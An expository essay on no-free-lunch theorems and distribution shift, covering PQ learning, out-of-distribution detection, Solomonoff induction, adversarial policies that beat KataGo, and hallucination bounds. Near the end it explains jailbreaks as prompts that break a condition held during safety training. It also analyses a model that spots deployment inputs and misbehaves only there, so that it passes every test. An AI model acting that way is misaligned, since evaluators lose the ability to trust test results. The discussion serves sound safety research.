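Certifying weighted-sum threshold rules is therefore at least as hard as PAC learning DNF formulas if P is arbitrary. The difficulty disappears if the learner may ask for the labels of inputs of its choice before it sees the test set. This was unexpected, because a 2025 result had shown that such queries don't help in a related model without shift.

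Progress has been faster under assumptions about P. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives a PQ learner for DNF formulas when P is uniform. For a formula with s terms over q variables, the learner's running time is q^O((log s)²), while the previous exponent was about √s.

Their algorithm repeatedly looks for a polynomial whose average, over the inputs that the predictor gives a particular label, is much larger under Q than under P, and then refuses the inputs responsible. Limiting how much larger these averages can be under Q is enough, much like a density ratio bound that applies only to polynomials. The accepted part of Q doesn't have to resemble P. For example, if P is uniform from −1 to 1 and Q from 0 to 1, a learner that refuses little of P must accept almost all of Q, so the accepted part of Q can't match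 P.

The same method gives a *tolerant* learner, which must also accept when Q is close to P but not equal to it. This guarantee is more useful because two real mailboxes are never exactly alike.

The usual guarantee is also weak when no function in the class is perfect. It bounds the error under Q by λ + L + ε, where L is the smallest error under P of any function in the class, and λ is the smallest sum of errors under P and Q that a single function in the class achieves. If P and Q are equal, λ is 2L and the bound is 3L + ε. With L = 0.05, the bound is above 15 percent, although ordinary learning gets close to 5 percent.

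In *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Stavropoulos (2026) proposes a different condition for acceptance. For every function in the class, the probability under Q that the predictor disagrees with it must be at most that function's error under P plus ε. The predictor's disagreement with the best joint predictor g under Q is therefore at most g's error under P plus ε. Adding g's error under Q bounds the predictor's error under Q by λ + ε.

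The condition doesn't involve test labels. Stavropoulos shows that a learner meeting this condition can also be used to get within ε of L when there is no shift, so known hardness results for noisy labels also apply to such learners. He also characterizes how many examples these learners need in terms of *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a class can fit random labels.

### Recognizing unfamiliar inputs

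In *out-of-distribution detection*, the learner sees only inputs from P, and the predictor must then determine whether each later input comes from P or from another distribution, O. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove a no-free-lunch theorem for this problem in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*.

The learner knows a family of possible pairs (P, O) but not which pair it faces. The theorem makes two assumptions about the family:

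- Its VC dimension is infinite. Here this means that there are arbitrarily large sets of inputs that the pairs in the family can divide between P and O in every possible way.
- It restricts only which inputs P and O can produce, not how often. If it contains one pair, it contains every other pair with the same *supports*, which are roughly the sets of inputs that P and O can produce.

No single sample size is then enough for all pairs in the family. The proof resembles the earlier one. Take N inputs that the family can divide in every way, and give a random half of them to P and the rest to O. The second assumption lets us make the inputs within each half almost equally common. Suppose that half of all later inputs come from O.

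After m examples, the learner knows at most m inputs that belong to P. Any other input is at least as likely to belong to O, so the best policy is to call it unfamiliar. This policy errs on every input from P that the sample missed, so the mean error is at least about 1/2 − m/N, or 0.49 with 1,000 examples and 100,000 inputs. The unavoidable error is smaller if unfamiliar inputs are rare. If they make up 1 percent of later inputs, a predictor that never reports one errs only 1 percent of the time.

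A finite VC dimension isn't enough for detection, even if the required sample size may depend on P and O. Garov and Chaudhuri give a counterexample of dimension 1 in which P and O have disjoint supports. A learner with a finite sample can't distinguish scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 from scores that take only a billion values in that range. If the scores are spread evenly, the learner must treat nearly the whole range as familiar. But if they take only a billion values, O may produce scores between those values that the learner also treats as familiar.

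Stronger assumptions make detection possible. In the table, a set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

| What is known about P and O | A finite sample is enough for each pair | One sample size is enough for all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | Not in general | Not in general |
| Supports more than a distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the diameter of P's support has a known limit |
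| Disjoint supports, and a limit on how abruptly the density of P, or of O, can change | Yes | Yes, if the diameter of P's support has a known limit |
| Disjoint supports, with P's support convex | Not with two or more features | Not with two or more features |
| The same, and P has a density | Yes | No, even if the diameter has a known limit |

When the supports are more than τ apart, the learner can accept every input within τ of a training example, because no such input can come from O. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and τ is 0.01. We divide the range into 100 intervals of length τ. The learner wrongly reports an input from P only if the input's interval contains no training example. The probability of this is at most 100/(em), or 0.4 percent for m = 10,000. With ten features instead of one, we would need about 10²⁵ cells for the same argument, so the guarantee is useless at any realistic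 sample size.

### Why the results are compatible

The impossibility of detection is compatible with the positive results for PQ learning because a PQ learner receives a batch of inputs from Q before deciding what to refuse, whereas a detector receives none from O. PQ learning is also easier because the correct labelling belongs to a known class of finite VC dimension, while the no-free-lunch theorem for detection concerns families of infinite VC dimension.

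A detector must also report every unfamiliar input, even one that would be easy to label. In the example with internal scores between 0.2 and 0.8, it must report an enquiry with a score of 0.95, but a PQ learner may label it spam. If two mailboxes receive the same eight kinds of message in different proportions, no detector can reliably tell which mailbox a message came from, but a filter that labels all eight kinds correctly works for both mailboxes.

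## Whether real tasks resemble the worst case

The usual reply to the no-free-lunch theorem starts from the fact that real tasks don't have randomly assigned labels. For example, nobody decides which messages are spam by flipping a coin for each kind. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, argues that the sequences an algorithm predicts badly may be completely random or "designed to trick it". A general AI system needs to work only in our universe, whose laws provide a lot of structure.

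The reply is right that real labels are not coin flips, but Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's theorem uses coin flips only to prove that a bad labelling exists. That labelling may be very regular. For example, if a learner returns 0 on every input missing from its sample, the worst labelling is "always 1".

### Structure as a short description

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some data is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs the data. A list of a million 1s has a very short program. Most lists of 0s and 1s have no program much shorter than the list, because there are too few short programs. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 1,000 inputs with 0 or 1, but fewer than 2⁹⁸¹ programs of at most 980 bits, so fewer than one in 500,000 of the labellings have a program that short.

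Goldblum and colleagues use this measure to derive their own no-free-lunch theorem. It concerns predictors that give each label a probability. Their *log loss* on an example is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability they gave to the correct label, so guessing between two labels costs 1 bit. If n examples have random labels of C kinds, then with probability at least 1 − δ every predictor has an average log loss on those examples of at least

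log₂ C − (K + 2 log₂ K + log₂(1/δ) + c)/n,

where K is the predictor's complexity and c is a small constant. With two labels, a million examples, δ = 0.01 and a predictor of 10,000 bits, this is about 0.99 bits. A short predictor therefore can't even fit random labels, let alone predict new ones.

The proof turns the predictor into a compression method that uses −log₂ p bits for each label, where p is the probability the predictor assigns to that label. A short predictor with a low log loss would compress the labels, which is almost never possible if they are random.

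The same argument can test whether real labels are random. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on tabular datasets and two datasets of small photographs, then compressed the networks. In most cases, the compressed network and the bits needed to correct its predictions took up much less space than a plain list of the labels, so those labels were almost certainly not produced by coin flips.

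### Whether neural networks favour simple rules

Structure in the data helps a learner only if its inductive bias favours that kind of structure. Goldblum and colleagues looked for such a bias in several ways.

They took tables on subjects such as flight delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per column. They then trained convolutional networks on these images. Such networks look for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture, which makes little sense for a table, but they predicted well anyway. A bound based on complexity accounts for most of this performance. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor's true error exceeds its error on m examples by at most

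√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

For a predictor that compresses to 10,000 bits and a million examples, this is 0.059 at 99 percent confidence.

They also tested GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, on number sequences generated by short formulas. For example, the formula (2 + i) × i generates a sequence that starts 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability the model assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, assigned simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did.

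GPT-3 might have learned this preference from its training text, so they repeated the test with untrained copies of GPT-2, whose parameters were still random. Of the 1,024 binary sequences of length ten, these networks were exponentially more likely to produce the ones that repeat a short pattern.

Goldblum and colleagues' last argument is against the view, for which no-free-lunch theorems are often cited, that an expert must pick a method for each task. They imagine choosing among 100 million trained models by comparing the models' error on 20,000 fresh examples. They calculate that, with more than 99 percent probability, the chosen model's true error will be within 3.4 percentage points of its measured error. (Their formula gives 2.4 points.) The required number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

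This shows that automatic selection is safe from overfitting, but not that any of the 100 million models is good. On a large domain with coin-flip labels, all of them would have a measured error close to 1/2.

Goldblum and colleagues conclude that no-free-lunch theorems are not directly relevant to building models and "should play no part" in debates about inductive bias. The evidence against Wolpert's equal weighting of all possible problems is strong. They say only that the textbook theorem's relevance depends on how well a learner's bias matches real problems.

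Their evidence on that match is more limited. Public data sets mostly cover tasks that someone expected to be learnable. Short programs can also produce much more than repeated patterns and short formulas, and Ebtekar and colleagues consider it an open question whether networks favour short programs in general. Goldblum and colleagues themselves point out that transformers spend a bounded amount of computation on each input, which prevents them from running many simple algorithms that would generalize well.

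### Preferences instead of prohibitions

One of the four, Andrew Gordon Wilson, later extended the argument about bias in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). The counting learner has a *restriction bias*, since it considers only rules of the form "at least t signs". Wilson instead recommends a *soft inductive bias*, which excludes no function but prefers some to others that fit equally well.

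Wilson's main example fits a curve w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w₁₅x¹⁵ to data. The learner minimizes its error on the sample plus a penalty, the sum of γʲwⱼ² over all j, with γ greater than 1. For γ = 2, a coefficient of x¹⁰ is penalized 1,024 times as heavily as an equal constant term. If the points lie on a straight line, the learner returns nearly a straight line, but it can still bend the curve when a straight line fits poorly. Wilson compared this penalized curve with a plain quadratic and an unpenalized curve of degree 15 on three problems of different complexity. Averaged over 100 fits, the penalized curve did at least as well as the others at every sample size.

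A soft bias can also replace a hard constraint that enforces a known symmetry. A molecule's properties don't change when it rotates, for example, and a network biased toward rotation-invariant rules can do as well as one restricted to them. When the symmetry holds only approximately, the softly biased network does much better.

A learner with a soft bias may choose from a class of infinite VC dimension, so it has no uniform guarantee. The complexity bound still holds on every distribution, but on the learner's worst distribution, the learner usually returns a predictor that fits the sample badly or has a long description, which makes the bound too weak to be useful. Ebtekar and colleagues note that we can provably prevent overfitting or underfitting, but apparently not both.

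### The bad labelling has a short description too

If most labellings are complex and most are bad for a given learner, it is tempting to conclude that simple labellings are safe. But for any learner that a computer can run, a short program produces a bad labelling:

1. Take the first 2m inputs in the domain and go through their 2²ᵐ labellings in a fixed order.
2. For each labelling, run the learner on every possible sample of size m and calculate its mean error. If the learner is randomized, average over its coin flips too.
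3. Output the first labelling on which the mean error is at least 1/4.

The proof of the no-free-lunch theorem guarantees that the search succeeds. The program contains only the learner's code, the number m and the instructions for the search.

Suppose the learner's code takes a million bits and m is 100 million. A standard code writes m in 53 bits, and the search instructions might take a few thousand more. The bad labelling covers 200 million inputs, but its complexity is only slightly more than a million bits. That is about half a percent of what a typical random labelling requires, so the bad labelling is highly structured by the measure that Goldblum and colleagues use.

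Simplicity does protect one ideal learner, which returns the shortest program that fits its sample. A program with an error above ε fits m examples with probability at most e^(−εm). If we allow longer programs a smaller share of the failure probability, we can add up these chances over all programs. The result is that, for a correct labelling of complexity K, the ideal learner's error is at most

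(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m

with probability at least 1 − δ. On the labelling that defeats the million-bit learner, its error from the same 100 million examples is at most about 0.7 percent with 95 percent confidence. A labelling that defeats the ideal learner itself must have a complexity of at least about 0.18m bits.

No computer can run this learner, because no program can determine in general which other programs will finish. A computable version uses only programs of at most L bits and stops each after T steps. It learns any labelling that a short enough program within those limits can compute. The search above still finds a bad labelling for it, but if m is large compared with the labelling's complexity, that labelling takes more than T steps to compute.

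A limit on computation can therefore rule out worst cases that a simplicity requirement allows. In the example, the number of labellings to search has about 60 million digits, and no physical process could go through them all. But the learner may also need a large search to get its protection, trying about 10³⁰ programs when L = 100.

A learner with ordinary computing power can fail on labels that are simple and take little computation to produce. Suppose we encrypt each input with a standard cipher and a secret 256-bit key, and use one bit of the result as the label. If the cipher and key take 10,000 bits in total to describe, the ideal learner's error after 100,000 examples is at most 7 percent with 95 percent confidence. Yet no known practical method predicts the labels of new inputs noticeably better than guessing. Assuming that labels come from a process with limited computing power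 helps a learner that has far more computing power than that process, but real learners seldom do.

The cipher example shows that a good defence of a learner has to mention the match between its particular bias and the task, not just the simplicity of the data. It doesn't show that ordinary tasks are hard, since few people want a filter that learns a cipher.

### Can experience justify the bias?

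Ebtekar and colleagues reply to Goldblum and colleagues by asking what complexity is measured relative to and why we should trust that measure. Any answer based on past success assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones, and the no-free-lunch theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues for sequences of tasks also applies to that assumption.

In a thought experiment about evolution, each creature in an infinite population computes a function that maps each number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Each day brings one input x, and only creatures that output x survive. If the first generation contained all functions equally often, only one survivor in 19 is right on a new input, the same fraction as without selection. Selection produces generalization only if the first population already favoured suitable functions.

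David Hume's argument for scepticism about induction presupposes that our methods need a general principle that the world is suited to induction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this demand for a general justification. They follow philosophers who doubt that any such principle makes sense and who justify inferences locally, from assumptions about the case at hand. In machine learning, the user supplies those assumptions by choosing a class of functions or a list of candidate models.

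This is enough to prefer some methods to others. On any distribution, with 99 percent probability, cross-validation on the 20,000 examples picks a model from the 100 million whose error is within about 5 percentage points of the best. Anti-cross-validation picks one equally close to the worst. But *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* points out that no model has an absolute justification of the form "works well whenever".

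Belot's *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) is less reassuring. A learner predicts each bit of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s before seeing it, and succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes. If it makes none after the first n bits, those n bits and its predictions determine the rest of the sequence. There are only countably many finite beginnings, so each learner succeeds on countably many sequences and fails on uncountably many. This comparison requires no assumption about how probable each sequence is, which is why Belot calls such results absolute.

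He also considers a weaker standard that allows infinitely many mistakes if their share tends to 0. Each learner then succeeds on uncountably many sequences, so he compares successes and failures by a topological notion of size. In a game that illustrates this notion, two players take turns adding a finite block of bits to a sequence, and one of them wants the learner to fail. After each of the opponent's moves, that player can double the sequence's length by adding bits that are each the opposite of what the learner predicts. The share of mistakes is then at least 1/2 after each of these moves, so it doesn't tend to 0. Because the player can always force failure, the set of sequences on which the learner succeeds is topologically negligible, or *meagre*.

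The difficulty remains even if nature is restricted to computable sequences. Belot shows that a computable learner's successes are still negligible in a version of this sense adapted to computation. He quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who in 1963 described how to defeat any learning machine with a regularity built for that purpose, by running the machine on the bits so far and always writing the opposite of its prediction. Producing this sequence takes little more time than running the machine, whereas the search for a bad labelling has to consider all samples. Some other machine can learn everything the defeated one can, plus the new sequence, so no machine is best.

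These results compare sets of possible sequences and don't measure how often we encounter each kind. They would hold even if every sequence that matters to us belonged to the negligible set.

### Solomonoff induction and its critics

Ebtekar and colleagues nevertheless propose a general inductive bias. They start from *Solomonoff induction*, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. It predicts a sequence by combining the predictions of all computer programs, weighting each b-bit program by about 2⁻ᵇ.

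Because of the weights, the combined prediction gives any sequence at least 2⁻ᵇ times the probability that a b-bit program gives it. So its total log loss exceeds the program's by at most b bits, however long the sequence is. Over a million predictions, it does worse than a 100-bit program by at most 0.0001 bits per prediction on average.

Program length depends on the programming language, so it is measured relative to an *information vantage point*, meaning everything the predictor can already look up. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but the phrase "Text of Hamlet" identifies it to anyone who has a copy. Similarly, existing software and data sets add only as many bits to a program's length as it takes to point to them.

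They prove that another predictor can beat this version of Solomonoff induction by at most the amount of information about the data that its code contains and the vantage point lacks, up to a constant. They also prove that no short program, even a randomized one, can be expected to create much such information. For example, a predictor with next year's stock prices in its code would do better, but nobody can write that predictor today.

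Ebtekar and colleagues accept that their predictor may be inaccurate and claim only that no realistic alternative is much better. The no-free-lunch theorem limits the accuracy a learner can guarantee, so someone who needs an error below 1 percent from a given number of examples still has to assume something about the task.

In their new proposal, Marcus Hutter and his two co-authors name McGregor, Herrmann, Neth and Sterkenburg as critics of the view that Solomonoff induction is the gold standard of inference. They also cite a result that Hutter published with Jan Leike in 2015. For sequences of any fixed length, a suitable programming language can distribute Solomonoff's weights in any way at all. At a fixed sample size, then, the rule "prefer short programs" does not favor any prediction until someone chooses the language. They answer this objection with the vantage point, which gives a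 reason for the choice. But that reason concerns what the predictor knows, so it does not guarantee that the chosen language will suit the real world.

Real systems cannot run Solomonoff induction because it is not computable, and Putnam's method defeats every computable approximation of it. The guarantee also applies only to log loss, which lets a predictor hedge. If Solomonoff induction must commit to 0 or 1, it gets every prediction wrong on some sequence, even though either "always 0" or "always 1" would be right at least half the time on that sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues consider the sequence unnatural because no program can compute it.

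### From a hard case to a claim about AI

Some writers draw much stronger conclusions from worst-case theorems. Sutherland discusses a 2024 paper in which Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that the task AI engineers set themselves is computationally intractable. They infer that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind.

Their theorem is about computing time rather than the number of examples. Sutherland finds the formal statement faulty and reconstructs a weaker one that the proof seems to support. Suppose a learner's running time grows only polynomially with the length of the input and, on every distribution realizable by a sufficiently rich class of circuits, the learner has a modest chance of doing slightly better than guessing. Then randomized programs could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick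 to check, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

Each fast learner probably has distributions on which it can't beat guessing. Sutherland adds that some of these are quick to compute, as in the cipher example. Other distributions are easy to learn, such as the one in which the right response to every input is "banana please". The theorem doesn't address whether human-like behaviour is among the learnable distributions, which is the question here. Sutherland doesn't claim to know the answer, but remarks that humans do it.

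The inference fails for the same reason as the older claim that no-free-lunch theorems rule out general intelligence. Both assume that a task that defeats one learner must defeat every learner. David Dalrymple, an alignment researcher quoted on AISafety.info, draws nearly the opposite lesson, that worst-case problems are too easy because brute-force search is already optimal by that standard. Similarly, in learning, no learner has a much lower worst-case error on a very large domain than one that guesses by coin flip, so we have to specify which tasks matter before we can rank learners usefully.

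More modestly, the theorem can be used to test explanations of why a method learns well. An explanation that would apply equally to coin-flip labels must be incomplete. One common explanation of this kind is that neural networks succeed because they can approximate any function. Ebtekar and colleagues call this misleading, because histograms can do the same. A small VC dimension is also an incomplete explanation. If we reverse the counting rules' classifications on any fixed set of messages, the new class still has d = 1, but it may contain no good rule for the mailbox. A small VC dimension implies that a good fit to the sample will carry over to new messages, but it doesn't explain why any rule in the class fits the sample.

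### When someone chooses against the learner

All these replies assume that nobody is trying to make the learner fail, but spammers try to make spam filters fail. A spammer only needs to find one message that the finished filter lets through, which doesn't require searching through all labellings. If the filter passes one in 1,000 variants of an advertisement, a spammer who can test 5,000 random variants has a more than 99 percent chance of finding one that passes, and can then send it to everyone.

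Unlike the adversary in the no-free-lunch theorem, the spammer chooses after training, but this difference shrinks if the company keeps retraining the filter. Each new filter learns from the latest spam, and the spammer can test that filter too and change the messages again. As in Putnam's construction, the opponent reacts to each prediction, which takes little more computation than running the learner.

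However, the spammer has less freedom than Putnam's opponent. The message still has to sell something, and the spammer does not control legitimate mail. A filter can use both facts, for example by checking where a link leads instead of how the message spells "money".

Ebtekar and colleagues describe a similar problem for language models. Let E be some condition that holds throughout training, and call a response "saferous" if it is safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe response in the training data is also saferous, so the data fit the rules "be safe" and "be saferous" equally well. They suggest that most *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, work by making such a condition false. For example, a jailbreak might put a request in a form that never occurred in the safety training.

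The training data fit each of these rules, just as the internal mail fit both labellings of the QR messages. In that example, the harm depended on how often such messages arrived. But an attacker looks for a condition that the training data left open and, after finding one, can exploit it in every prompt.

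## Failures of trained AI systems, and what testing can establish

An attacker searches for inputs for which the training data did not determine the correct response. Researchers have measured how well this search works in the board game Go, where every game has a clear winner and programs can play thousands of games.

### A Go champion that loses to a weak player

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move.

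Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary, a second program that learned only to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network on any position, but it had no access to the network's parameters. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

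At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, yet the adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against it. The adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits per move, which would take more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the game records and, without computer help, used it to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

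The failure comes from a covariate shift that the adversary chose. Ring positions are far more common in the adversary's games than in KataGo's games against itself, but the rules of Go determine who should win from a given position in the same way in both. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't describe this case, because the adversary, like the spammer, searched for weaknesses after training, with access to the finished network. The correct judgement is also easy to learn, since people can teach novices how to defend against the trick.

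### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from ring positions. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even though KataGo used only 32 visits per move. If those games were a random sample, we can say with 95 percent confidence that this adversary wins at most about 6 percent of such games. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 percent of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits per move.

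Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternately trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines small local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table gives the win rates of adversaries trained against each defence.

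| Defence | Visits per move by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All these adversaries use some form of the ring trick. Another adversary exploits a different weakness. It gets KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. It won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

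The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, a newly trained adversary won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. The defended program also beat every adversary from the earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, but defending against an attacker who can adapt is hard.

This loosely resembles the difference between non-uniform and uniform guarantees, but nine rounds don't prove that a tenth or a hundredth would also fail. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defence, so faster attack methods might let developers train against many more attacks.

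Other kinds of models have a similar history. *Position* (2025) describes how training on attacked inputs stopped attacks that alter an input in a single step, so attackers began using several steps. Defensive distillation countered those attacks until attackers found a way around it too.

### Shifts without an opponent

Most distribution shifts are not chosen by an adversary, and their effects vary widely. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues tested many image classifiers on familiar images and on shifted ones, such as wildlife photographs from new cameras. Accuracy usually fell under the shift, but models that did better on familiar images usually did better on shifted ones too. When the two accuracies were suitably rescaled and plotted against each other, the models lay close to a straight line. This pattern was much weaker for some shifts, including one to tissue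 images from another hospital.

Covariate shift alone doesn't imply such a line. In the mailbox example, "at least two signs" has lower error than "all three signs" on internal mail and much higher error on enquiries. The line was observed for particular models and shifts, so anyone who relies on it for a new shift has to assume that shift is of the same kind.

In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on small logic problems, each with some facts, some if-then rules and a question. Such problems can be generated by choosing the rules first and deriving the answers, or by choosing the answers first and then picking rules that fit them. Logic determines the correct answer in either case, so moving from one kind of problem to the other is a covariate shift.

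Zhang and colleagues found in 2023 that a model with near-perfect accuracy on one kind of deduction problem did not maintain that accuracy on another. György and colleagues trained their model to write out each step of the deduction, and its accuracy was 1.0 on the kind of problem it had trained on and 0.999 on the other.

They also cite a 2025 system by Lin and colleagues that translates mathematical problems from ordinary language into a formal one. It was correct on 76 percent of problems like those in its training data and on 46 percent of others. This drop is 30 percentage points, compared with 0.1 in the other case. These failures fit the theory of distribution shift, but no theorem predicts their size without a further assumption, such as a density ratio bound. The logic experiment also shows that changing what the model learns to produce can remove most of a drop in performance that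 might seem to come from the shift itself.

### New tasks that people can solve

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reports that people can solve all the puzzles. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score among the leading AI models available at the time was about 0.5 percent.

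The low scores in March are analogous to the no-free-lunch theorem, since models that did well on many other tasks did badly on the puzzles. They aren't an instance of it, because the theorem proves that a learner will fail on a labelling constructed for that learner and its sample size. The puzzle designers proved no such result, and the models had no labelled sample of the test puzzles.

A high score by a later model would not count against the theorem either. A later model comes from a different learner with different data, so it may succeed at a task its predecessor failed. The new learner will also do badly on some distributions, but the theorem doesn't imply that these resemble puzzles people can solve.

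### Facts that occur only once

Language models also make errors without distribution shift, on facts too rare to learn. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a lower bound on such errors in their 2024 paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The bound concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts.

Suppose a model learns from a sample of true statements of people's birthdays and then generates more of them. If the missing mass is 0.2, a fifth of new statements from the same source concern people who are not in the sample. The model could avoid false statements by repeating only those in its sample, but it would then give a total probability of 1 to statements that make up only 80 percent of the source.

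A model is *calibrated* if, when we group statements by the probability the model gives them, each group is about as common in the model's output as in the source. Such a model must give a total probability of about 0.2 to statements outside its sample. It has no information about which of the 365 possible birthdays is right for an unfamiliar person, so about 364/365 of that 0.2 goes to false statements, and the model hallucinates about 20 percent of the time.

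The Good-Turing estimate, which is the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data, makes the bound measurable. With high probability, the hallucination rate is at least this estimate minus the model's calibration error and some terms that are small when the sample is large and false statements far outnumber true ones.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Vempala and two co-authors, 2025) extends the argument to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". It compares generating an answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. A model can be used for the second task by accepting answers to which it assigns a probability above some threshold. Apart from correction terms, including one for calibration, the model's rate of wrong answers when generating is at least twice its error rate when judging. If 20 percent of birthdays appear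 only once in the training data, a calibrated model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also explains why later training doesn't remove these errors. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday therefore scores 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores. If benchmarks deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when it had a better than 75 percent chance of being right.

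Of the failures described here, hallucination is the closest to the proof of the no-free-lunch theorem. In both, the test distribution is the same as the training distribution, and the sample carries no information about the labels of inputs it doesn't contain. The proof constructs a bad labelling, whereas Kalai and Vempala assume that real facts are arbitrary. That assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for sums, which a model can calculate without having seen them.

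The bound doesn't make hallucination unavoidable for every system. Suzuki and colleagues showed that, with enough data, hallucination becomes rare on any fixed distribution. A system can also look facts up or decline to answer, though declining makes it less well calibrated.

### From a passed test to safe deployment

A system with failure rate p on the tested distribution passes n independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). This probability is below 5 percent when p is above ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. If a system passes 100,000 such tests without a failure, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate on that distribution is below 0.00003.

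This result holds for any system, regardless of how it learned or how complex it is. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't weaken it, because the tests evaluate one finished predictor on one distribution. But with ten million uses a day, even a failure rate just below 0.00003 allows nearly 300 failures daily.

The limit also depends on whether the tests are independent and how many failures the graders notice. If testers write 100 questions and make 1,000 variants of each, and all variants of a question pass or fail together, they have run only 100 independent tests, and the limit is 3 percent. If graders notice only half of all failures, the limit doubles.

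The distribution of inputs can also shift in deployment. If the density ratio is bounded by B = 1,000, the density-ratio inequality raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.00003 to 0.03, or up to 300,000 failures a day in the example. The testers would need 100 million tests without a failure to bring the limit back to 0.00003. If B exceeds about 33,000, the limit from the original 100,000 tests is above 1 and rules out no failure rate. Without any bound on the ratio, no number of tests is enough to limit the failure rate in deployment.

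Testers can establish much more if they know which requests could lead to a catastrophe. Suppose that only one request in 10,000 could. A random sample of 100,000 requests then contains about ten of these. If the testers instead draw all 100,000 tests from the dangerous requests and see no failure, the failure rate on those requests is below 0.00003, and the rate of catastrophic failure over all requests is below three in a billion.

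This requires testers to recognize the dangerous requests in advance and to include them in the same proportions as in actual use. KataGo's developers couldn't have done this for ring positions before 2022, because apparently nobody knew they were dangerous. If testers can grade the answers, they can use a random sample of real requests, so that the test matches actual use at first, but the requests may change later.

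### A model that can recognize a test

Suppose a model can tell some deployment inputs from test inputs. Let a be the probability that it classifies a deployment input as "deployment", and b the probability that it classifies a test input that way. Then the density ratio bound B must be at least a/b.

Suppose the model behaves badly exactly when it classifies an input as deployment. If it mistakes 1 percent of tests for deployment, it will fail about 1,000 of 100,000 tests, and the testers will notice. To have at least a 5 percent chance of passing them all, its error rate on tests must be no more than about 3 in 100,000. But if 1 percent of real requests contain some sign of deployment that never occurs in tests, the model can behave badly only when it sees that sign, and so pass every test while failing on 1 percent of real requests.

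Tests can't guarantee how a model will behave in deployment if the model can detect even one sign that reliably distinguishes some deployment inputs from tests. The model doesn't have to recognize most tests for the guarantee to fail. However, being able to tell tests from deployment doesn't show that a model behaves differently in deployment. Evidence about how it uses the difference has to come from something other than these tests.

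Testers can train a classifier to separate test inputs from real ones. If it succeeds, the tests are distinguishable, and testers can try to make them more realistic. If it fails, they have ruled out only the differences that this kind of classifier can detect.

### Would a model outside its training distribution still be capable?

Learning theory counts every wrong label equally, but a system that stops working does less harm than one that competently pursues the wrong goal. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that a model trained by gradient descent can behave intelligently only through parts that were active on the training distribution. A forum thread, *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, derives from this the conjecture that a model won't act intelligently in situations too unfamiliar for it to remain aligned.

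Several respondents reject the conjecture. One points out that the abstractions alignment depends on may fail sooner than those capability depends on. Another cites experiments on *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for a goal its designers did not intend. Although these experiments used toy environments, they refute the conjecture as a general rule. They are also compatible with Christiano's own claim, since the skills were active during training.

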